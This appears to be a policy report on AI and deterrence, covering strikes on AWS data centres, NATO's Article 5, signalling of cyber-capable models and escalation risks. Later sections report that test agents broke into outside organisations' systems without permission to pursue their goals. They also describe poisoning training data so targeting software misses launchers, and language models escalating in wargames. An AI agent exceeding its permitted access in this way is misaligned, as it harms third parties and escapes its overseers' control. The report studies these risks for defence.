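AWS listed 25 services as interrupted and 34 as impaired after the drone strikes, according to heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones*. The affected services included rented servers, storage and databases, which other companies had built their products on. In Fortune, Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking, payments and deliveries. Reuters called the strikes the first known case of military action disrupting a data centre of a major American technology company.

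On 24 March AWS told AFP that the war had disrupted its Bahrain region again. Late that month Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as potential targets, and in April a second AWS site in Bahrain was damaged, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). By the end of April neither the Bahrain nor the UAE region could support customers' applications. AWS stopped billing and expected repairs to take several months, according to *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. Cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain site, and Iranian state media claimed it had been destroyed. The United States attacked an Iranian data centre in response to Iran's strikes, according to Egypt Independent.

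On 15 September AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). In Bahrain it had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not already moved, and it promised another update in early 2027. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies they could still reach.

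Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual safeguards failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. If three equal zones share a load and two fail, the third must do three times its normal work, which it can manage only if each zone had been running at a third of its capacity or less. Ten equal sites could lose two and still carry the load if each had been running at 80% of capacity or less. Spreading a load over many sites therefore requires much less spare capacity, as long as the attacker doesn't hit more of them.

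### What the strikes show about deterrence

American military power did not protect an American company's buildings. But Iran was already under attack, and its leader was dead. Iran could expect further harm if it waited, and retaliation would add little to the harm it was already suffering. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether a threat would restrain a government at peace.

Iran's aim is also uncertain. The Iranian news agency Fars said the targeting was deliberate, and the American armed forces use AWS, but Kahn found no public information on whether the strikes affected any military work. If they didn't, Iran's gain came from frightening investors and Gulf governments.

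Iran also tried to deter others. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and companies in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI firms that help Iran's enemies. Iran may have made building in the Gulf more expensive without stopping it. EnterpriseAM found that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects there had mostly continued, though insurance costs had risen sharply. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its planned one-fifth share of a giant campus in the UAE, more than a year after the announcement.

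### One building, many users

Armed forces now run important software in commercial data centres, a mixing of military and civilian users that analysts call entanglement. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Ukraine's Delta military system runs on the public cloud and that AWS hosts Maven, an American system that helps to identify targets. According to Georgia Tech, when an American soldier uses Anthropic's model Claude, the work usually goes to a secure AWS cloud that holds secret government data. These arrangements give an enemy a reason to suspect that a particular building in Dubai or Bahrain was doing military work, though they don't prove it.

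The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives. A building counts as one if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data centre that serves both an army and a hospital can meet this test. The attacker must still take precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

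Suppose a data centre holds an army's targeting software, a hospital's records and a bank's payment system. If the army can switch to another site in ten minutes and the hospital has no second copy, a strike would bring little military advantage and do great civilian harm, so it would probably be unlawful. If the army has no backup, the advantage is larger and the same strike is easier to justify. Military backups therefore help to protect civilians who rely on the same data centre.

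*جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency, accepts that a data centre's military importance does not make every attack on it lawful, but concludes that Iran's strikes were lawful because the sites supported American operations. That conclusion needs evidence about what those sites were doing, and an army's use of Amazon's cloud elsewhere is not enough. Russia's defence ministry made a similar claim about the Ukrainian data centres that Russia attacked in September. NATO set its own precedent by bombing telecommunications facilities in Belgrade during the 1999 Kosovo war.

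Entanglement also makes an attack harder to interpret. An enemy may aim at the targeting software, but the government first sees a hospital without records and a bank that can't make payments. Conversely, a criminal gang that locks a hosting company's servers for ransom may also cut off an army's supply system, and in a crisis the army could mistake that for the start of a war.

### When could an attack lead to Article 5?

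Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, allies treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each ally then takes the action it considers necessary, which may include armed force. The Gulf lies outside the treaty area, so the strikes on AWS there could not trigger Article 5. A missile that hit a data centre in Frankfurt would be an armed attack on Germany, whoever owned the building. Ireland hosts many large data centres but is not a NATO member, so a missile strike there could destroy data belonging to several allied governments without hitting allied territory.

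Cyber attacks are harder to classify. At their 2014 summit in Wales, NATO allies declared that cyber defence was part of collective defence, but left the North Atlantic Council, the Alliance's main decision-making body, to decide case by case whether to invoke Article 5 over a cyber attack. In 2021 they added that a series of smaller attacks might together amount to an armed attack, and the 2022 Strategic Concept repeats this.

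NATO allies have not said publicly how many deaths, how much financial loss or how long an outage would be enough to invoke Article 5. Nor have they said how close together smaller attacks must be to count as one, whether destroying data without hurting anyone could qualify, or how sure they must be of the attacker's identity. After a cyber attack shut down government services in 2022, Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations, but it did not invoke Article 5. Allies have invoked it only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

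This vagueness can help or harm deterrence. If the Alliance published an exact threshold, an attacker could stay just below it and expect almost no response. A vague threshold leaves the attacker to guess how likely the allies are to respond together. With the earlier figures, an expected gain of 6 and a loss of 20, a cyber attack is worthwhile unless the attacker puts that chance above 30%. A guess of 35% would deter it, but an attacker that expects 32 governments to argue for weeks may guess 10%.

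Governments may also need time to find out what has happened. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* that in November 2026 intruders breached the US Air Force's main cloud platform, and a serious cyber incident forced Britain's welfare department to take down its online benefits and pensions services. Investigators were still looking for the cause of the British incident. Kunertova urges the Alliance to agree in advance on its escalation thresholds and what would trigger a response. Allies could do that privately while keeping their public position vague.

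### Copies abroad or retaliation?

MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia before a Russian strike destroyed its Kyiv data centre on 23 September 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that only about one in 20 customers lost service. If the attacker aimed to cut off customers, this backup removed about 95% of the gain. In the earlier example, with G = 10 and s = 0.6, the same reduction would lower the expected gain from 6 to 0.3. Even a 2% chance of losing 20 to retaliation would then outweigh that gain.

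Copies protect data and ordinary services better than they protect AI capacity. A trained model copied abroad is of little use without enough chips to run it, so copying it does not reduce what an attacker gains by destroying a supercomputer. Reducing that gain would require a second supercomputer elsewhere, which in peacetime would either stand idle or do work that someone would have to give up in a war. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) cites experts who say the Pentagon has little spare capacity to replace what it might lose.

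Some governments already keep copies of their data abroad. In 2017, Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to store its government data there, in what the two countries call a data embassy. AWS holds more than 15 petabytes of data for over 60 Ukrainian public bodies. CEPA says that many NATO allies still store their data in a few vulnerable places at home, and wants NATO to encourage more data embassies. As a legal basis, it cites Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which commits allies to maintain their ability to resist armed attack. The owner of the data must trust the host country, and the copy needs protection from any malware that infects the original.

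National laws can make it harder for companies to protect data by copying it abroad. Gulf states require companies to keep sensitive data inside the country, as Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran* notes. After the Yandex strikes, Russian military bloggers complained that a 2019 law on internet sovereignty made backups abroad difficult.

On-site protection also has limits. Operators can put screens around generators and hang nets to catch drones or hide equipment, but aviation law usually forbids them to jam or shoot down aircraft without permission. Russia's defence ministry said it had shot down 479 drones on the night of the Vladimir attack, but the data centre still shut down. The UAE is considering underground sites and may split its planned campus among several places. Dispersal forces an enemy to hit more targets but gives the defender more sites to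 guard.

Threats of punishment have a weaker record so far. Ukraine and Russia had already struck each other's online retailers' warehouses before Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centres in September 2026, so Moscow had reason to expect retaliation in kind. Russia still hit at least six sites, and Ukraine then struck Yandex. "We always respond in mirror-like fashion," President Volodymyr Zelensky said, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). Ukraine's retaliation may make Russia more cautious later, but the prospect of it did not prevent the first strikes.

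The two countries were also already fighting a long war. A threat of punishment may work better in peacetime, when an attacker still has something to lose, and would be most believable after an open missile strike on allied soil. Copies and spare capacity look like the better investment against cyber attacks and sabotage, where the attacker may stay hidden and the allies may disagree. Private cloud companies would have to make much of that investment, but they have little commercial reason to pay for servers that stand idle until a war.

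## How can a state signal a capability made of software?

An ally that has bought spare servers, or a model that finds holes in enemy networks, still has to persuade an adversary that they work. In the running example, new defence software cuts the attacker's chance of success, s, from 0.6 to 0.4, and an attack is no longer worthwhile once s falls below 0.5. For the software to deter an attack, the attacker must therefore think it more likely than not that it works. A government can show that a missile works by launching one, but it has no equally simple way to demonstrate software.

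### What a missile test proves

Any government can say that it is strong and determined, so an adversary learns little from words alone. A costly signal is one that a bluffer would be unwilling to send because of its cost. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public threat or promise that would damage them politically at home if they broke it. They sink costs when they bear the cost up front, for example by mobilising troops.

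Suppose a government would lose 5 by retaliating and nothing by backing down. It will back down, and its adversary knows this. If a public pledge means it would lose 7 by backing down, retaliating becomes the better choice. Schelling's example is a house buyer who can refuse a higher price because he has made a bet that he would lose by paying it. Spending 3 on moving troops is a sunk cost, so it doesn't change the later choice and shows only that the stakes are worth at least 3 to the government. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands with a pledge than by sinking costs, but the pledge brings a higher risk of war. Real leaders do sometimes bluff, which Fearon left as a puzzle.

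Both signals concern what a government is willing to do. A missile test shows what it is able to do, because a state without a working missile can't stage a successful flight in front of foreign radars. Suppose an adversary sees a 20% chance that its rival has such a missile, that half the states with one would test it in a given year, and that 1% of those without one could fake a convincing test. A successful launch raises the adversary's estimate to about 93%. If the rival instead issues a press release about a targeting model, and 90% of states with the model and 70% of those without it would do the same, the estimate rises only from 20% to 24%.

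An adversary can learn from a troop deployment because it costs money, satellites can count the vehicles, and the soldiers can both fight and serve as a trip wire. An article in War on the Rocks lists other ways to show off arms, including parades, flyovers and displays staged for satellites. An AI model can't be shown in any of these ways, and displaying the servers wouldn't reveal what software they run.

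### Reveal or conceal

A state could prove its software works by using it where the adversary can see, but the adversary may then learn how to defeat it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) contrasts a new tank, which still works after the enemy has read about it, with clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once the enemy knows about them. The United States has allegedly looked for ways to disable North Korean missiles before launch through hacking and electronic warfare. If North Korea learned which flaws these methods exploit, it could fix them. A method kept secret deters nobody, like the doomsday machine in *Dr Strangelove*, but an adversary may not believe a state that announces one without proof.

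American tracking of Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s shows how much a state can lose when a rival learns of its capability. Washington kept its success secret for fear that Moscow would make its submarines quieter. After a spy ring revealed the secret, Moscow did so, and the Americans needed years to recover some of their tracking ability.

Green and Long suggest that a government deciding what to disclose ask whether it could replace the capability and how easily the adversary could counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command. It was hard to replace and probably easy to counter, so Washington kept it secret. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying.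 Other methods could collect similar intelligence, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) found that the same two factors influence disclosure in long peacetime competitions more generally.

The running example gives a rough rule for when to reveal the software. Let *f* be the adversary's estimate of the chance that it can fix the weakness before a war. Once the adversary knows about the software, it expects *s* to fall by 0.2 × (1 − *f*), which is enough to deter it only if *f* is below 0.5. If the defender conceals the software, the adversary still estimates *s* at 0.6 and attacks, although the true value is 0.4. Revealing deters better when a fix would take years or the defender has other methods in reserve. Concealing mostly helps a state win a war it failed to prevent. But concealing can deter better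 when the adversary already fears the worst, because a demonstration would replace that broad fear with one flaw to repair.

Some states have revealed a capability while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat stealth. *Assessing the Applicability of Natural Language Processing to Traditional Social Science Methodology* (2025) recounts another case from Green and Long's research, in which officials leaked a presidential directive so that Moscow would know that American missiles were aimed at its political leadership. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes the general point that a navy can show that it can hit ships from a given distance while hiding the technical data. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*,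 adds that a rival may waste money defending itself against something it only half understands. This is risky with nuclear powers, which might spend the money on more warheads.

AI alters this choice for cyber weapons. A traditional cyber weapon depends on specific flaws in a rival's systems, so demonstrating it once can make it useless. A model that finds flaws can keep finding new ones. Suppose it has found 100 usable flaws in a rival's networks. If the state demonstrates one and the rival repairs it, 99 remain. If the rival then searches with a slightly weaker model and repairs 69 more, 30 remain. The state loses less by revealing such a model than by revealing a single exploit, but the warning still helps the rival prepare.

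### Data centres and benchmark scores

Data centres are the easiest AI signal to see, and they cost too much for anyone to build one as a bluff, but most of the money comes from companies that expect customers to repay it. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two mechanisms to Fearon's pair: instalment costs, which the sender keeps paying later, and reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start but can partly recover. In Quek's experiments, all four made signals more credible when costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI, with examples including public promises to test models, spending on test facilities, continuing checks on how chips are used, and investment in models that people can interpret.

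A commercial data centre is a reducible cost, meaning an upfront expense that can be offset later. It reveals little about a government's willingness to fight, because the owner recovers the money by renting out servers either way. A foreign defence ministry can infer from it roughly how large a model the country could train and how many copies it could run, but not whether the armed forces have a claim on the chips or whether any model works in battle. A supercomputer that a defence ministry had bought and refused to rent out would reveal more about the government's intentions, but it would reveal no more about the software.

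Publishing a benchmark score costs almost nothing, and developers choose which scores to publish. If the model is on sale, though, a foreign ministry can buy access and repeat the test. ThaiCERT (2026), Thailand's computer emergency team, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attack code. A ministry could infer that Astra has this skill, but not whether its own networks contain suitable flaws or how far Astra's ability extends beyond the test, because a model with a perfect score might also solve harder tasks.

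Scores can also mislead about who is ahead. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck, while American ships with far better technology kept their missiles inside the hull. A government that ranked its rivals by public scores would miss any model an army had trained on secret data and never published.

### A developer's own warning

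OpenAI's rating of its Astra model put a greater burden on the company than a benchmark score would have. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in its safety rules. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, which OpenAI had never given to a model before. A Critical model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

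OpenAI had published those rules in December 2023, which partly committed it in advance to following them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also warned that the new safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A company that didn't believe its own rating would have had reason to avoid these disruptions.

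The rating is still weak evidence of military power. OpenAI wrote the definition and judged the result, and a reputation for dangerous models may attract customers and investors. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as much stronger. OpenAI was also warning the security community rather than threatening a foreign government, and ThaiCERT took the announcement as a reason for defenders to prepare for AI-driven attacks. CSET cautions that not all signals are intentional and that companies may count costs differently from governments. From the rating alone, a foreign ministry can infer that engineers who know Astra well consider it dangerous, but not whether American cyber forces have the model or what they would do with it.

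OpenAI also limited Astra's strongest cyber tools to a small group of testers. Giving up sales makes the rating more believable. The restriction also resembles how the United States handled stealth, because everyone learns that the tools exist but a rival can't run them on its own networks to find out which flaws they would exploit. The ministry doesn't know which testers have access, and even allied governments' access may depend on American decisions. The ministry can expect the advantage to be brief, since open-weight models are only months behind.

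### Tests by an independent body

A government institute that publishes its methods gives a foreign ministry better evidence of a model's capability than a developer does. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first to finish it at all. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

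The jump from three to six could be luck, since each version had only ten attempts. If both versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better nearly one time in five. AISI's other result is more persuasive, because the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, an industrial network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had not released a new model, so a ministry that watched only for product launches would have missed the improvement, just as one that only tracked missile launchers would miss an improvement in the missiles' accuracy.

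With a 30% success rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. But AISI's networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. On a monitored network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and end the attack.

By December AISI had a harder test, Zero Energy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that the institute spent five months building it and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no planted route for the attacker to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The median successful run cost $168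 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

AISI disclosed that a setup error had given the models more initial access than it intended. Admissions like this make the results easier to believe for a foreign ministry that might distrust a close American ally's praise for American models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He adds that the test network may be more secure than many real ones.

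The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A foreign ministry can therefore infer that at least one British government body has used an unrestricted version, which a customer can't buy. If the ministry is 95% sure of the test results, and guesses that there is a 70% chance its enemy's cyber forces have the unrestricted model and a 50% chance the model works against monitored networks, it will see about a 33% chance that the whole threat is real. That is below the 50% needed for deterrence in the running example. Better testing by AISI could remove only part of the doubt.

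### Use against real targets

Use in war reveals more about a software capability than any test, because the network is real and defended. Ukraine's Delta system has shown Russia for years what connected sensors and weapons can do. Russia couldn't disable it just by learning how it worked, probably because it relied on many sensors and trained units rather than one hidden flaw. By Green and Long's reasoning, such systems are good ones to display.

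Cyber operations are harder to display. Canada's government, the European Commission and a British government department recently suffered separate AI-assisted attacks, according to The Straits Times. Such attacks signal a state's capability only if other governments can identify that state as the attacker, and they don't show how much the AI contributed or whether the attacker could do the same to a military network. A state that claims responsibility gains credibility but also exposes itself to retaliation and helps the victim's investigators.

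### Should the Alliance deter by ambiguity?

Kunertova recommends that NATO "deter by ambiguity". The Alliance would show that it can recover from an attack and warn that deliberate interference with its decision-support systems could have serious consequences. It would keep secret its exact thresholds, its responses and how its sensitive AI systems work. An adversary can't judge what attacking a system would achieve without knowing how it works. Kunertova adds that the Alliance must be able to tell sabotage from malfunction and that secrecy must not weaken its internal accountability.

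In one of Kunertova's own scenarios, AI gives nobody a decisive military advantage, but Western armed forces, Russian officials and AI companies all boast of breakthroughs, and governments race for advantages that don't exist. Nuclear powers start to see routine exercises as cover for a pre-emptive strike, and better surveillance as a threat to their ability to retaliate. A policy of secrecy would withhold the evidence that might calm them. Gorodkov (2026), in *Impact of Digital Technologies upon Strategic Stability*, observes that Cold War stability rested partly on clear signals and fairly predictable behaviour in crises.

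In the running example, the adversary gains 10 from a successful attack and loses 20 if it is attacked. A secret system that lowers the adversary's estimate of s by 0.1 therefore makes attacking worth 1 less. Waiting also becomes worth 1 less if the adversary raises the probability it assigns to being attacked by five percentage points. If secrecy raises that probability by more than five points, the system makes war more likely, even though it makes victory harder for the adversary.

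Ambiguity also makes bluffing easier. In Fearon's model, the sacrifice a signal requires discourages bluffing, but silence requires none, so an ally with a poor system can hide behind it as easily as one with a good system. An adversary that suspects a bluff can test it with a small, deniable cyberattack. Secrecy can also hurt the defender's own forces. Green and Long describe American war games in which players learned only that secret weapons would work, which one participant called "magic pixie dust". Holmes points out that crews who never practise with a hidden weapon may use it badly.

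*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests publishing red lines while keeping response options and intelligence sources secret. The Alliance could similarly reveal some capabilities and hide others. Showing resilience is relatively safe. If the Alliance switches off a data centre during an exercise and its targeting software resumes elsewhere within ten minutes, foreign observers learn that a strike would achieve little, but not how to prevent the recovery, as long as the backup sites stay secret. Knowledge of flaws in Russian networks should stay hidden, because Russia could repair them.

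The hardest case is an AI system that might help find Russian missile submarines. If the Alliance says nothing, Moscow may assume the system works, and boasting would confirm its fears. Allies could deny privately that they are seeking a disarming strike, perhaps over a hotline like the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but Moscow would have no way to check the denial. Ambiguity about such a system is dangerous, and restraint in what the Alliance builds may reassure Moscow more than any statement.

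### Europe's cyber debate

European governments are having a similar argument about cyber weapons. Alexander Klimburg argues in CSIS's *Enter Europe's Cyber Deterrence* that resilience, sanctions and the threat of NATO retaliation have not stopped Russian sabotage and hacking. Researchers counted 219 suspected incidents in Europe between 2014 and 2025, nearly half of them in 2024. Klimburg calls for compellence, which means pressuring an adversary to stop something it is already doing, and for being open about it. He cites the Cartwright Conjecture, that a state can't deter with cyber weapons it never talks about. On this view, secret retaliation looks timid and may invite further attacks.

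Since 2018 NATO has had a public scheme that lets its commanders ask members to carry out offensive cyber operations, but the scheme depends largely on the United States. In November 2025 Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, proposed a national cyber force of 1,200 to 1,500 people, eventually growing to 5,000. He argued that in hybrid conflict, perception matters more than certainty. A month later the European Commission called for a voluntary scheme to support offensive cyber capabilities "as credible deterrence", without explaining how it would work.

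The CSIS paper proposes that about half a dozen European states form a joint cyber operations group. A single spokesperson would announce its operations, so that Russia could not easily blame one member. This might persuade governments that would never act alone to take part. But it would weaken the signal, because leaders tie their hands by making promises that voters can punish them for breaking, and a joint spokesperson would not answer to voters.

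Evidence that openness deters attacks is also limited. In 2018 the United States began to confront hostile hackers continuously and explained the policy in public. It later became quieter about specific operations, and serious attacks on American targets continued throughout. Nitro Zeus, a leaked American plan to cripple Iran's infrastructure, reportedly cost "millions, maybe billions" to prepare, so a European version might be expensive as well as unproven. Some European analysts consider strategic cyber deterrence overrated, especially compared with even a small nuclear force.

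If European states do want credit for their operations, they would reveal the least by claiming it after an operation has ended, when the victim is usually already looking for the intruder's way in. The group could publicise what it has done, preferably with enough technical evidence for outsiders to check the claim, and stay silent about the access it still has. Moscow would then know that the group was willing to act, but after seeing only small operations it would still be unsure what the group could do in a war.

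## How could AI make a crisis escalate?

In a crisis, each side watches for the first sign of attack, and an adversary that has to guess what secret software can do is more likely to misjudge an event. RAND researchers defined escalation in 2008 as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Leaders may escalate on purpose, to win or to make the other side back down. Escalation is inadvertent when one side mistakes an act for an escalation that the other did not intend. AI could contribute to inadvertent escalation in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

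### Less time to decide

Software that finds targets and plans strikes faster leaves the other side less time between the first warning and the first explosion, so its leaders can check fewer reports and consult fewer people. They may act on the first alarm or authorize commanders in advance to fire, and either choice leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake.

Suppose leaders think there is a 2% chance that an attack is under way, and their warning system sounds an alarm in 95% of real attacks and on 1% of quiet days. An alarm raises their estimate to about 66%. A second, independent system with the same error rates would raise it above 99% if it also sounded an alarm, or lower it to about 9% if it stayed silent. But if the second check takes 15 minutes and the leaders have only ten, they must decide while there is still about a one-in-three chance that the alarm is false.

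AI can also give leaders time, for example by finishing the second check in five minutes. The danger of escalation is greater when both sides' machines react to each other without human approval. Kunertova describes a scenario with "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons interact too fast for anyone to step in. She advises the Alliance to delegate some command authority in advance, because a debate among governments during an attack could paralyse it. But a commander who may fire without asking could do so after a false alarm.

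### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. In a headquarters, planning software could recommend a strike, and busy staff might check the recommendation less carefully than they would a colleague's work. The commander would then see a confident recommendation that several officers appear to have approved.

Time pressure makes officers more likely to miss errors in an AI system's recommendations. If the system makes 200 recommendations a day and ten are wrong, officers who have an hour to check each one and catch 80% of the errors will miss two, while officers who have five minutes and catch 20% will miss eight.

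*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and finds that the military group has better calibrated views of AI and is less prone to automation bias. Training in decision-making and in AI seems to help, but it doesn't automatically cure the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it came from a machine. These results are encouraging, but future officers may differ from the colonels and generals who would handle a crisis, and the paper recommends repeating the experiment with mid- and late-career officers. It also warns that decisions at the top of a military organisation can cause harm even if no operator trusts the software too much.

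The experts Kunertova consulted considered people the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data, algorithms and compute. People fall for deceptive messages, reason badly under stress and lose skills they hand over to machines. An officer who no longer estimates enemy positions by hand is less likely to notice when the software gets them wrong. The experts rated compute the least vulnerable, which looks optimistic after Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres.

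### Faults that look like attacks

An ordinary software fault can start an escalation if it happens when leaders are expecting an attack. They know an enemy would probably begin by disabling their warning or targeting software, so if that software fails, they may assume the attack has begun and put their forces on alert or strike back. The adversary, which did nothing, would see an unprovoked threat and respond in turn.

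Suppose that an army's warfighting cloud, the shared computing and data services its units fight with, breaks down on one day in 100. Suppose also that an enemy about to attack would have a 50% chance of disabling it first. On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is one in 100,000, an outage raises that chance to about 0.05%. In a crisis, when leaders put the chance at 5%, the same outage raises it to about 72%.

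Software may also fail more often when thousands of people suddenly need it. If the cloud breaks down on five days in 100 during the crisis, the chance that an attack caused an outage is about 34%. Leaders who know only the peacetime failure rate would estimate twice that. Armed forces that run software in commercial data centres also have to consider whether criminals or other customers' mistakes caused the outage.

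A team that identified the cause correctly nine times out of ten would lower the estimated chance of sabotage from 72% to about 23% if it found a fault, or raise it to 96% if it found sabotage. The team needs time, and a working backup can provide it by preserving commanders' picture of the battlefield. Commanders who lose that picture may feel they must act while they still can instead of waiting for the diagnosis.

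### Attacks that look like faults

If an attacker corrupts a model quietly, the victim may mistake the attack for an accident. For example, the attacker might plant mislabelled pictures in the training data so that the software overlooks one type of missile launcher. Operators notice a few misses, report a bug and carry on. The attacker sees no reaction, concludes that the victim either hasn't noticed or doesn't mind, and tries something bolder. By the time the victim discovers the operation, the damage may have been growing for months, and its government may respond much more harshly than it would have to the first intrusion.

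The experts in Kunertova's study thought adversaries would most likely blind the sensors on surveillance systems, feed misleading information to algorithms, damage undersea cables, or spy on suppliers' laboratories. Operators could easily mistake a blinded sensor for a broken one, or the effects of misleading data for those of poor training. Kunertova adds that complex systems have accidents even when nobody interferes with them, which makes interference harder to prove.

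A government that treats every unexplained failure as an attack will miss little sabotage but will sometimes retaliate for a software bug. If it waits for proof, it will retaliate by mistake less often but miss more sabotage. Only better evidence, such as detailed logs and a protected copy of the original model for comparison, reduces both kinds of mistake.

### Actions that no government ordered

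An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. An agent could create an international incident without any official intending it. For example, it might break into another organisation's network because doing so helps it achieve the goal its developer gave it. If the intrusion is traced to servers in the developer's country, the victim has to decide whether that country's government was behind it.

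In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents they were testing had entered outside organisations' systems without permission. If an American company's agent broke into a Russian arms manufacturer during a crisis, Washington would deny ordering it. But Washington would also deny an operation it had ordered, so Moscow would learn almost nothing from the denial. Publicly known accidents also make false denials more believable, because any government can now claim an agent got out of control.

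Kunertova expects adversaries to make such claims and advises the Alliance not to move its red lines in response. Keeping them fixed removes much of the reward for lying, but the Alliance might then punish a government for something it didn't order. Allies would probably want more understanding if one of their own companies were responsible.

A government could make its denial more convincing by giving the victim the agent's complete logs. Suppose the victim initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the government ordered the intrusion, and that 80% of innocent governments but only 10% of guilty ones would hand over the logs. Receiving them would lower the victim's estimate to about 11%. But even an innocent government might refuse, because the logs might reveal how a valuable model works or which flaws it has found.

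Threats of retaliation can make an AI agent's owner more careful about where the agent runs and which systems it can access, even though they can't frighten the agent itself. This works only if the owner, usually a private company, has something to lose when the retaliation targets its government.

### Wargames with machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reported on a wargame in which human players commanded forces with autonomous systems. Some players changed how much freedom the machines had to show resolve, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. The game was exploratory, so it can show how such escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

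In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented nations, each run by a language model. The nations interacted for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) also describes this design. The game began from three different situations. Most models escalated, and some started arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation came in sudden jumps that followed no predictable pattern.

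*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with national-security experts in a two-move wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions but differed systematically on the rest, and the models could be more aggressive. How aggressive they were depended on whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion among the players or just for the team's decision. The simulated discussions had little real exchange, and the models could not reproduce how players' backgrounds and preferences affected their choices.

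Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change a model's advice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) let models write their advice freely. For most models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the randomness built into the models' answers did. Some of the recommended courses of action had almost nothing in common.

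### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. One state had 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 but a much larger army.

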